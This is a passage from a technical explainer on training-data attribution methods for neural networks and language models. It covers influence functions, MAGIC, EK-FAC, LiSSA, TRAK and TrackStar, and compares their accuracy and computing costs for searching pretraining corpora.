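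| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The right formula helps every time, but at high learning rates the estimates can remain almost useless. Each step is a straight-line approximation, so larger steps produce larger errors, which accumulate until the end of training. For examples removed near the end, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at every learning rate tested on the digits. Deng and colleagues also derived a measure that predicts which examples have the largest errors. It needs no retraining, and its rank correlation with the actual errors was 0.83 to 0.89.

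These errors matter when a developer uses the scores to choose training data. Looking further ahead in training captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. In a test on the digits, scoring examples by their effect 5 steps later worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps later worked best at 0.0001.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the randomness from training by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. The final loss on a query then depends only on the weights given to the training examples, and its derivative with respect to each weight is exactly that example's influence on that particular run. MAGIC calculates these derivatives by going backwards through the training steps and adding up each example's contributions.

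Going backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, and storing all the states would take too much space. MAGIC instead keeps a few states and recomputes the others, using the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). For T training steps, REPLAY stores about log T states at a time and runs T + T log T steps in total.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1 percent of the training data, retrained, and measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, called the linear datamodeling score. MAGIC reached 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC correctly predicted the size of the changes in loss as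 well as their ranking.

These figures may be so much higher than Deng and colleagues' partly because the tests differ. Removing 1 percent of the data has a larger effect than removing one example from one step. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only a little, and many standard training setups aren't smooth in this sense. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data in those steps.

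The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods can reuse most of their work for further queries, while MAGIC has to start again each time. A hundred queries would take as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs. That is possible for a small classifier or a short fine-tuning run, but not for the pretraining of a large language model.

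### One model or all the models that training could produce

MAGIC explains a single training run, but a developer who plans to retrain with new random choices may care more about the range of models the data could produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the outputs of many runs with the example and many runs without it. This difference can be measured as a change in the mean or variance, or as the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of outputs would have to move to match the other.

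Removing a training example can change a model's outputs a lot without changing their mean. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 in every run. Without a certain text, half the runs give 0.95 and the other half 0.45. The mean is still 0.7, so the text has no influence on average, but the probability now depends on the run. In a small regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the point that changed the distribution most shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different point had the largest effect on the mean. They also found handwritten digits that changed the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the predicted effects. The method still requires several training runs to show how the outputs vary, though it doesn't need a new set of runs for each example removed.

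Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take a single trained model and consider a cloud of parameter settings around it. They give each setting θ a probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²),

so settings with a low training loss are likely, and γ keeps the cloud close to the trained parameters θₛ. With a positive score for a helpful example, the Bayesian influence is

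Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ)),

the covariance of the two losses over the cloud. It is positive if settings that do badly on the training example also tend to do badly on the query. Giving the example more weight makes those settings less likely, and the average loss on the query falls.

The formula has no Hessian, so flat directions aren't a problem. When the Hessian can be inverted, the leading term is the ordinary influence function. In the three-point regression, the ordinary estimate of how much removing (3, 6) raises the loss on the query (2, 4) was 0.33. The covariance without the γ term is higher, at 0.42, because it also includes the curvature of the two losses. The true effect is 1.74, much larger than either estimate.

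To estimate the covariance, a program takes noisy training steps around the finished model and records the losses. On CIFAR-10, the method predicted the effects of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature, but took five times as long. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling properly around the finished model. For the largest models they timed, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on a small set of 400 training sequences and 18 queries, but they didn't check those scores by retraining because it would have taken too much compute. In their 2026 conference presentation, they give the method's limits as 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters, and list the choice of settings such as γ as an open question.

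### Why the scores of a group don't add up

Most of these methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its members. For two examples a and b, the true effect is

Δ(a and b) = Δ(a) + Δ(b) + an interaction,

and the sum leaves out the interaction. For redundant texts, the sum is too small, as with the thousand documents that repeat one fact. It can also be too large. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with a probability of 0.9 by combining a fact from one text with a fact from another. Removing either text may lower the probability to 0.3, and removing both may lower it no further. The individual drops add up to 1.2, which is twice the drop from removing both and more than the probability was to begin with.

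Removing a larger group of examples also moves the model further from the point where the calculation started. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the linearization error rose sharply, and so did the difference between retraining from scratch and retraining from the finished parameters. MAGIC's scores were almost exact for small changes, but its predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share removed from 1 to 20 percent.

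This makes the scores of large models hard to check. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups, because the effect of one example can disappear in the noise of retraining. But a group large enough to have a measurable effect may also be large enough for interactions between its examples to matter. Random groups, like those in the MAGIC test, contain mostly unrelated examples. A developer is more likely to want to remove all the texts by one author or all the copies of one article, and interactions are probably strongest in those groups.

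## Making the curvature calculation affordable

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian only to multiply it by each query's gradient, and a researcher may have only a few dozen queries. Multiplying it by the training examples' gradients instead would require one product for every passage in the corpus.

Iterative solvers, like the one Koh and Liang used, have to start again for every query. K-FAC and EK-FAC replace the curvature matrix with a simpler one, invert it once, and reuse the inverse for all queries.

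### Solving for one query at a time

With the Gauss-Newton Hessian G and damping λ, the product for a query with gradient v is the vector x that satisfies

(G + λI) x = v.

A solver improves its guess for x by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the curvature, which doesn't require the full matrix. The product of the Hessian H and a vector u is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along u:

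Hu ≈ (∇R(θ + εu) − ∇R(θ)) / ε.

Two gradients are therefore enough, and a similar shortcut works for G. Memory use then grows with the number of parameters rather than its square.

The conjugate gradient method solves the equation by searching for the lowest point of a quadratic function. It chooses each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo the progress made along earlier ones. But the method needs the same curvature at every step, so each step has to go through the whole training set. Grosse and colleagues say this is why researchers seldom use it to calculate influence in neural networks.

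Koh and Liang found it more practical to use LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which needs only a small random batch at each step. Starting from r₀ = v, it repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁,

where G̃ is the curvature on the current batch and α is a number small enough to keep r from growing without limit. After many steps, αrⱼ is close to x. According to *FastIF* (2020), the full procedure also repeats all this several times with new batches and averages the results.

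The number of steps depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. Suppose the highest curvature is 10 and the lowest is 0.01, both including the damping. Then α can be at most 0.1, and in the flattest direction each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining error. Getting within 1 percent of the answer takes about 4,600 steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. A hundred queries would take 460,000 steps, because v is different for each one.

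LiSSA also needs suitable settings. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that LiSSA works well "after some tuning". *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) shows how to choose α, the batch size and the number of steps from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries). An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, and that number is the eigenvalue. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures in the directions of its eigenvectors.

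Good settings can't make LiSSA converge if the curvature is strongly negative. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) gives the smallest eigenvalue of a ResNet's Hessian as about −5, with damping of only about 0.0001. With α = 0.1, the component of r in that direction would grow by half at every step. This is another reason to use the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

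In 2022, Schioppa and colleagues proposed a way to reuse the calculation across queries. Their method uses Arnoldi iteration, which also multiplies vectors by the curvature, to find the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. It then represents every gradient by its components in those few directions, so later queries are fast. This brought influence functions to image models with 300 million parameters, the largest before the study by Grosse and colleagues. However, the inverse of the curvature gives the most weight to directions of low curvature, which the method mostly discards.

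### K-FAC, one layer at a time

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, takes advantage of the way a layer calculates its output. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to get the output s = Wa. For a single token, if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, the gradient with respect to W is

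∇W = g aᵀ.

The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is therefore just aᵢgⱼ. The curvature entry that links this weight to the one from input k to output l is the average of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ over the data. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

average(aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ) ≈ average(aᵢaₖ) × average(gⱼgₗ).

The first set of averages forms a matrix A, with one row per input, and the second forms a matrix S, with one row per output. Together they determine every entry of the layer's curvature block, which is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S (each entry of A multiplied by the whole of S). Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a program has to invert only the two small matrices. If V is the part of the query's gradient that belongs to this layer, arranged like W, the product without damping is

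S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

A feed-forward layer in a language model might have 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, so 67 million weights. Its exact curvature block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and would fill 18,000 terabytes at four bytes each. A and S, the two smaller matrices used to approximate it, have 285 million entries together and fit into 1.1 gigabytes. At 100 trillion operations per second, inverting the exact block would take about 96 years, while inverting A and S would take less than a tenth of a second.

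### Correcting the eigenvalues

The product of averages is exact if the inputs and the output gradients are independent, but in a trained network they may well not be. Take a layer with one input, a, and one output, whose gradient is g. If a and g are both 2 for half the tokens and both 0 for the rest, the true curvature, which is the average of a²g², is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of g², also 2, and gets 4. If instead a is 2 when g is 0, and 0 when g is 2, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gets 4.

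EK-FAC, which George and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one. In the small example, it would get 8 in the first case and 0 in the second. For a language model, the procedure for one layer is as follows.

1. Run a sample of training text through the model and record the layer's input a at every token.
2. Draw each next token from the model's own predictions, calculate the gradient of its loss, and record g.
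3. Average aaᵀ to get A and ggᵀ to get S.
4. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, Q_A and Q_S. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the Kronecker products of these.
5. Go through a sample of text again, express each text's gradient in these directions as Q_Sᵀ(∇W)Q_A, and average the square of every entry. These averages form a matrix Λ of corrected eigenvalues.
6. Add the damping λ to every entry of Λ.

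For each query, the program then calculates

Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) / (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ,

where the division goes entry by entry. The tokens in step 2 come from the model's predictions because the averages then match the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Using the real next tokens would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues consider less suitable.

The corrected eigenvalues add 67 million numbers for the example layer. Including the eigenvectors, EK-FAC stores 352 million numbers, 5.25 times as many as the layer has weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues therefore split the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks.

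EK-FAC still ignores the curvature between weights in different layers, so a score can be divided exactly among the layers. Within a layer, it ignores the remaining links between eigenvectors, and it finds those eigenvectors as if the tokens of a text were independent. If the gradients at 512 tokens are unrelated, the average square of their sum is 512 times that of a single token, but if they are identical, it is 262,144 times as large. Step 5 measures the gradient of the whole text, so the corrected eigenvalues have the right size even if the eigenvectors are somewhat wrong.

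Damping can change the scores more than these details suggest. Grosse and colleagues set the damping term λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 19.9, 0.09 and 0.01, λ would be 0.67. The two flat directions differ ninefold in curvature, but after damping their weights in the score differ by only 12 percent. If λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the calculation divides every component by nearly the same number, so the ranking is the same as that from a plain dot product between gradients.

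### Tests against slower solvers

Grosse and colleagues tested how closely EK-FAC, LiSSA and the plain gradient dot product matched the proximal Bregman response, the small edit to a finished model that influence functions approximate in deep networks. They scored 500 random training examples at a time on small networks trained on tables of numbers and on images. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both did better than the dot product. The results were similar for five queries on a language model with 810 million parameters. With several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit the factors.

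They then used EK-FAC on models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters, but did not repeat the comparison on these models. Even for the 810-million-parameter model, approximating the standard took many training steps. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores probably miss some patterns of influence.

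In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give exact run times for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million MLP and attention parameters. They treated the conjugate gradient solution as correct and measured how closely the other methods matched its ranking of 500 training texts for each of ten queries.

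| Method | Spearman correlation | Set-up time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | taken as correct | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.071 | 3.4 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |

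EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA from the first query and less than conjugate gradients from the fifth. However, EK-FAC's correlation of 0.612 is only moderate and measures agreement with another solver, not with retraining. LiSSA and conjugate gradients would give the same answer if both ran long enough, so LiSSA's 0.518 suggests that even 1.25 hours per query wasn't enough. Leaving out the attention layers, which held a quarter of the parameters and contributed 14.5 percent of the total influence, saved little time here.

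Researchers have since used these approximations on larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scales several attribution methods to models with 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. In the speed tests, each layer's inputs and output gradients were compressed to 64 numbers where the software supported it, which also makes A and S tiny. Kreer and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with 2.8 billion parameters but found that the top results were poor, perhaps because they searched only 400 training sequences. Repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

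### From a fine-tuned model back to pretraining

The models that people use have usually gone through fine-tuning, while most of their knowledge comes from pretraining. Bao and colleagues extend influence functions across both stages. They assume that fine-tuning minimizes its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

where θ_pt stands for the pretrained parameters and α now sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum θ_ft, the gradient is zero:

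∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

If removing a pretraining text shifts θ_pt slightly, θ_ft has to shift as well to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating gives

(H_ft + αI) dθ_ft = α dθ_pt.

The ordinary influence formula supplies the pretraining shift, and the query's gradient converts the final shift into a change in behaviour. Apart from a constant factor, the score of pretraining text z for query q is

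∇f(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

The calculation requires two inverses, one for each stage, and Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC for both. The gradient of the pretraining text comes from the pretrained model, so the formula still works if fine-tuning replaced the output layer.

Developers don't normally include this penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether it would have mattered. In two pairs of models, fine-tuning had moved the parameter vector by at most 8 percent of its original length. With α = 0.0001, the penalty would have added 0.018 to a final loss of 1.61 in one pair and 0.005 to a loss of 0.82 in the other, so it would have changed fine-tuning very little. But the formula assumes that fine-tuning reached a minimum. Under that assumption and with this α, only 1 percent of the pretraining shift remains in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of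 0.01. A short fine-tuning run might preserve much more.

In a test on BLOOMZ, a model with 560 million parameters, Bao and colleagues tried to find the sentences that state the answers to factual questions. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, the two-stage scores found them more reliably than BM25, gradient dot products or influence calculated from the fine-tuned model alone. With damping of 10⁻⁴, both kinds of influence score did about as well as the dot product. None of the methods came close to finding all the sentences. In another example, a different model wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China, but the highest-scoring Wikipedia article stated that they are not a tradition there.

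### Does better curvature give better scores?

The proximal Bregman response and the conjugate gradient solution both contain the Gauss-Newton curvature, so tests against them favour methods that include it. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) instead compared the scores with the effects of retraining. They used small fully connected networks and 1,617 digit images of 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data. The closer a method's curvature was to the true Hessian, the better its scores generally predicted the effects of retraining. The exact Hessian did best, slightly ahead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, followed in order by the Gauss-Newton Hessian without links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

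They also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the curvature and to the total loss of accuracy in the scores. The table gives these shares as percentages for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data.

| Simplification | Curvature error, 10 passes | Accuracy lost, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | Accuracy lost, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
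| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Dropping links between layers | 6.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Switching to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| Switching to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

A small error in the curvature can harm the scores more than a large one. Early in training, the switch to the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for most of the lost accuracy, although it barely changed the matrix. Near the end of training, all the methods performed similarly, so there was less to gain from better curvature. Hong and colleagues used no damping and tested no transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so the errors that do the most harm may be different in those cases.

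The results on language models are mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models and checked whether the highest-scoring sentences contained the grammatical construction or fact in question. K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity without curvature was always the weakest. Correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues, which mattered in the digit networks, brought no clear improvement here.

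The alternative is to replace the inverse curvature with the identity matrix, which reduces the calculation to a comparison of gradients. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) calls this simple but aggressive. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues in which this simplification often matched EK-FAC on fine-tuned models. The cosine between gradients also did better in the similarity tests by Hanawa and colleagues, but those tests didn't measure influence.

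The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Unrolled differentiation yields the inverse curvature only if training takes enough steps for the parameters to settle. With a thousand steps of size 0.00001, leaving out the curvature changes the estimated shift by at most about 5 percent wherever the curvature is below 10. The identity matrix can therefore be nearly right for a short fine-tuning run with plain gradient descent. The curvature should matter more in pretraining, which takes far more steps. This is consistent with the advantage of K-FAC over plain gradient similarity in Sindlinger and colleagues' pretrained models.

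Better curvature may also fix only a small part of the error, because even an exact inverse Hessian would describe only the final model and not the steps that led to it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times on different selections of the data. EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.257 with the actual losses. SOURCE, which uses approximate curvature from several checkpoints, reached 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole run, reached 0.983. The losses were therefore highly predictable, even though EK-FAC predicted them poorly.

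## Searching a whole pretraining corpus

With a good approximation of the curvature, preparing a query takes little computation, but the influence formula also requires the gradient of every training example that might have mattered. Computing these gradients for a pretraining corpus means running the model forwards and backwards over all of the text again. Grosse and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars for the large models of 2023. A straightforward program would repeat this computation for every query.

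Saving the full gradients on disk wouldn't help, because reading one back would take longer than recomputing it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, and a disk delivering 10 gigabytes per second needs 1.6 seconds to read it. A processor performing 100 trillion operations per second could recompute the gradient for a 440-token passage in about 0.2 seconds.

### Two shortcuts from 2023

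Grosse and colleagues first used a keyword search to select candidates. They ranked training sequences with a variant of BM25 that considers whether a word occurs in a sequence but not how often, and calculated influence only for the 10,000 best matches. With 512 tokens per sequence, the model has to process about 5 million tokens per query instead of the whole corpus.

The filter also limits which texts can appear in the explanation. If two queries have different influential texts, the model may have learned the two answers from different material, or the keyword search may have returned different candidates. A text that influenced the model without sharing words with the query never gets a score. A story about a castaway pleading for rescue might shape how a model responds to the threat of being switched off, but a keyword search would probably discard it. Grosse and colleagues point out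 that such abstract connections are some of the most interesting to find.

Their second shortcut, query batching, avoids this bias. A training example's gradient is the same for every query, so a program can compute it once, compare it with many queries and then discard it. But the program has to hold the gradients of all the queries in memory, already multiplied by the inverse curvature, and only a handful fit at full size.

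These gradients compress well. Within one layer, a text's gradient is a sum of products g aᵀ, one for each token, so 30 pairs of vectors describe the gradient of a 30-token query exactly. This is no longer true after multiplying by the inverse curvature, but Grosse and colleagues found that keeping 32 pairs caused negligible error in the scores. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, 32 pairs contain 655,360 numbers, while the full gradient contains 67 million. Hundreds of queries then fit into memory and can be scored in a single pass over the training text.

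Batching lets many queries share one pass over the corpus but doesn't reduce the computation that pass takes, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a sample. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the keyword search had found. To be safe, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, or roughly 5 billion tokens.

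Matching the keyword search is a modest standard, though. The highest scores in their scans roughly followed a power law, with the share of sequences scoring above x proportional to x^(−α). For a query about shutting down an AI assistant, α was 2.28. If the same law held across the whole corpus and the sample covered 1 percent of it, the corpus's top score would typically be about 100^(1/2.28), or 7.5, times the sample's. A sample can therefore show what kind of text influences an answer, but it will probably miss the most influential individual texts.

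### Compressing the training gradients

Both shortcuts require knowing the queries in advance. To answer a new query without another pass over the corpus, a program has to store, for each training example, something far smaller than its gradient.

Random projection multiplies a gradient by a matrix P of random numbers, with one row for each number to keep. Take u = (3, 1, 0, 2) and v = (1, 2, 1, 0), whose dot product is 5. Choose a random sign for each position, add up the signed entries of each vector, and multiply the two sums. The signs (+, −, +, +) give 4 × 0 = 0, the signs (+, +, −, +) give 6 × 2 = 12, and (+, +, +, −) give 2 × 4 = 8. Any single result is nearly useless, but the average over all 16 possible patterns is exactly 5. A projection to d numbers averages d such results, so

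(Pu) · (Pv) ≈ u · v.

For two vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles, the typical error is 1/√d. With d = 65,536, that is about 0.004, but some errors in a search through 365 million passages are likely to be much larger. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 0.025, so a relevant passage would need a similarity clearly above that to stand out.

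Park and colleagues used random projection in TRAK, which they introduced in 2023. TRAK also calculates the curvature after the projection. If φ(z) is the projected gradient of example z, it adds up φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ over the training examples to get a matrix R, and the core of the score is

φ(q)ᵀ R⁻¹ φ(z).

R is a d × d matrix, small enough to invert whole, or in blocks if d is large. TRAK uses the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct output, instead of the gradient of the loss.

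At the scale of language models, the projection itself becomes difficult. An ordinary random matrix that projects 8 billion numbers to 65,536 has 524 trillion random entries, and applying it would take about 50 times as much computation as computing the gradient of a 440-token passage.

Pruthi and colleagues described a way around this in their 2020 paper on TracIn, and Choe and colleagues developed an equivalent method, LoGra, in 2024. Both project the two sides of each layer's gradient separately:

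P_g (∇W) P_aᵀ = Σₜ (P_g gₜ)(P_a aₜ)ᵀ.

The program compresses each token's input a and output gradient g before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. For the layer above, compressing a and g to 64 numbers each takes two random matrices with 1.3 million entries in total and produces a compressed gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Projecting the full gradient directly to the same size would take a matrix with 275 billion entries.

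The two-sided method can be less accurate than a one-sided projection. If two tokens have identical inputs of length 1 but output gradients at right angles, the true dot product of their gradients is zero. With 64 numbers per side, the two-sided estimate is typically off by about 1/√64, or 0.125, while a one-sided projection to 4,096 numbers is typically off by 0.016. Some of these errors will cancel when a program adds up many tokens and layers.

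### TrackStar's recipe

TrackStar combines the two-sided projection with several corrections that keep a few unusual parameters or passages from dominating every search. For each text z, Chang and colleagues calculate

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

and scale the result to length 1. The score is the dot product of the query's vector with the training example's vector, and because both have length 1, it is a cosine.

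V contains one number per parameter, an average of that parameter's squared gradients. Adafactor, the optimizer that Chang and colleagues used, already keeps these averages during training. Suppose one parameter's gradient is typically around 100 and another's around 0.1. A passage with gradients of 50 and 0.3 for these two parameters gets 0.5 and 3 after the division, so the second parameter, whose gradient is unusually large for it, counts for more than the first. The correction has to come before the projection because the projection mixes the parameters together.

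The projection P then reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Chang and colleagues included every parameter except the token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, whereas Grosse and colleagues used only the MLP layers.

R is a curvature matrix like TRAK's, but Chang and colleagues mix two versions of it:

R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train.

R_train comes from the training examples and R_eval from the queries. If a thousand queries have the form "X is located in the following country:", their gradients share components that reflect this wording. Any passage full of similar sentences would then score well for every query, whatever X is. The shared components are large in R_eval, so multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks them. Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 for C4, which reduced the weight of roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 components.

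Scaling the vectors to length 1 had the most obvious effect. Without it, long, irrelevant passages often ranked at the top, because they tend to have large gradients.

With these corrections, two passages whose corrected gradients point in the same direction get the same score even if one gradient is ten times as long, so a TrackStar score doesn't estimate how much the loss would change without a passage. A score also depends partly on the other queries in the set, because they contribute to R_eval. A different type of query needs a new R, but the stored projections can be reused, so the model doesn't have to process the corpus again.

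### What the index costs

Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on C4 for two epochs (complete passes through the data). C4 contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The computing requirements below are calculated from these sizes, not measured.

At two bytes per number, the projected gradients need 48 terabytes, about 122,000 times less than the 5.8 exabytes (5.8 million terabytes) needed for the full gradients. Chang and colleagues report that their actual index was 87 terabytes, which is consistent with four bytes per number if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes. They stopped at 65,536 numbers per passage because of memory limits, although results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as the projection grew.

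A standard rule puts training at 6 operations per parameter per token, of which 2 are for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Computing every gradient once therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (160 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²¹ operations,

half as much as the two-epoch training run. On a thousand processors that each perform 100 trillion operations per second, this would take 21 hours, not counting the projection.

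Searching the finished index takes much less computation than building it. One query takes 48 trillion operations, or about half a second on one such processor. But reading 48 terabytes from a disk at 10 gigabytes per second takes 80 minutes, so it still makes sense to process many queries together.

The next table extends the calculation to a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a little over twice the size of the collection that OLMoTrace indexes. The calculation assumes passages of the same average length as in C4.

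| | C4, 8 billion parameters | Ten trillion tokens, 8 billion parameters | Ten trillion tokens, 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 365 million | 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Full gradients | 5.8 exabytes | 365 exabytes | 4,560 exabytes |
| Projected gradients | 48 terabytes | 3,000 terabytes | 3,000 terabytes |
| Operations for one gradient pass | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
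| Time on 1,000 processors | 21 hours | 56 days | 1.9 years |

All of these figures grow in proportion to the size of the corpus. The storage is large but plausible for a company that trains such models, though the last column may be optimistic, since a larger model might need more than 65,536 numbers per passage. The gradient pass is harder to justify. If a model sees each text once in pretraining, the pass takes as much computation as the training did, so building an index roughly doubles the total computation. The index also describes only one set of parameters, so a new version of the model would need a new one.

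### The software of 2026

*dattri-LLM* reduces the work of comparing gradients without approximating them further. It can hold a layer's gradient in two forms. The factored form keeps the input and output gradient of every token, and the full form multiplies them out. For texts i and j, the dot product of their gradients is

Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ · aₛ⁽ʲ⁾)(gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ · gₛ⁽ʲ⁾),

where t runs over the tokens of the first text and s over those of the second. This gives the same answer as multiplying out both gradients, but it has to compare every token with every other.

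Liu and colleagues' software chooses between the forms separately for each layer and operation by estimating how many operations each form would take. For two texts of 512 tokens and the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the factored form needs about 5 billion operations and the full form 69 billion. To compare 32 texts with 32 others, the factored form needs 5.5 trillion and the full form 2.3 trillion, because each full gradient is computed once and reused in 32 comparisons. In speed tests on models of the Qwen family, the software was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

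It processed 6.9 sequences per second on four Nvidia H200 graphics processors for a model with 110 billion parameters when comparing gradients without curvature, and 5.6 with EK-FAC. The rival libraries could not complete the EK-FAC test at this size. But the test used only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens and four queries, so the EK-FAC run took about a minute and a half. At the same rate, C4 would take 1.8 years and ten trillion tokens would take 110 years. For a model with 7 billion parameters, EK-FAC reached 83.9 sequences per second, so C4 would take 43 days. These estimates are slightly too long because the measured times include fitting the curvature, which a long run might do only once.

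Storage would also be a problem. The speed test compressed each layer's gradient to 64 × 64 numbers, but the 110-billion-parameter model has 560 such layers, so each of its vectors would have 2.3 million numbers, 35 times as many as TrackStar's.

Liu and colleagues also measured how compression affects accuracy. They trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. Their method, which follows the steps of the AdamW optimizer, ranked the effects of these removals more accurately when it kept 8,192 random gradient entries per layer instead of 512, but took two to three times as long. With full gradients on GPT-2, it reached a rank correlation of 0.845, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833.

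*dattri-LLM* can also save gradients while the model is training. A training run computes them anyway, so this avoids the second pass over the corpus. However, the developer has to set it up before training starts, and each gradient comes from the model as it was at that step. That suits methods such as TracIn, which add up contributions during training, but ordinary influence functions need all the gradients from the finished model.

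Bergson supports both strategies. It can build an index on disk and search it for the closest vectors, either exactly or, for very large indexes, with a faster approximate method. It can also stream through the training text, score each sequence against queries chosen in advance, and keep only the scores. Streaming can use uncompressed gradients and needs almost no storage, but new queries require another pass through the text.

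Quirke and colleagues timed gradient collection on 10 million tokens, about 1/16,000 of the size of C4, using up to 16 processors and models of up to 12 billion parameters. In their comparison with retraining, TrackStar's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.184 with the actual losses, below the 0.257 of uncompressed EK-FAC. Neither library's published tests approach the scale of a full pretraining corpus. The main example at that scale is still Chang and colleagues' search of C4.

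### Avoiding the large model's gradients

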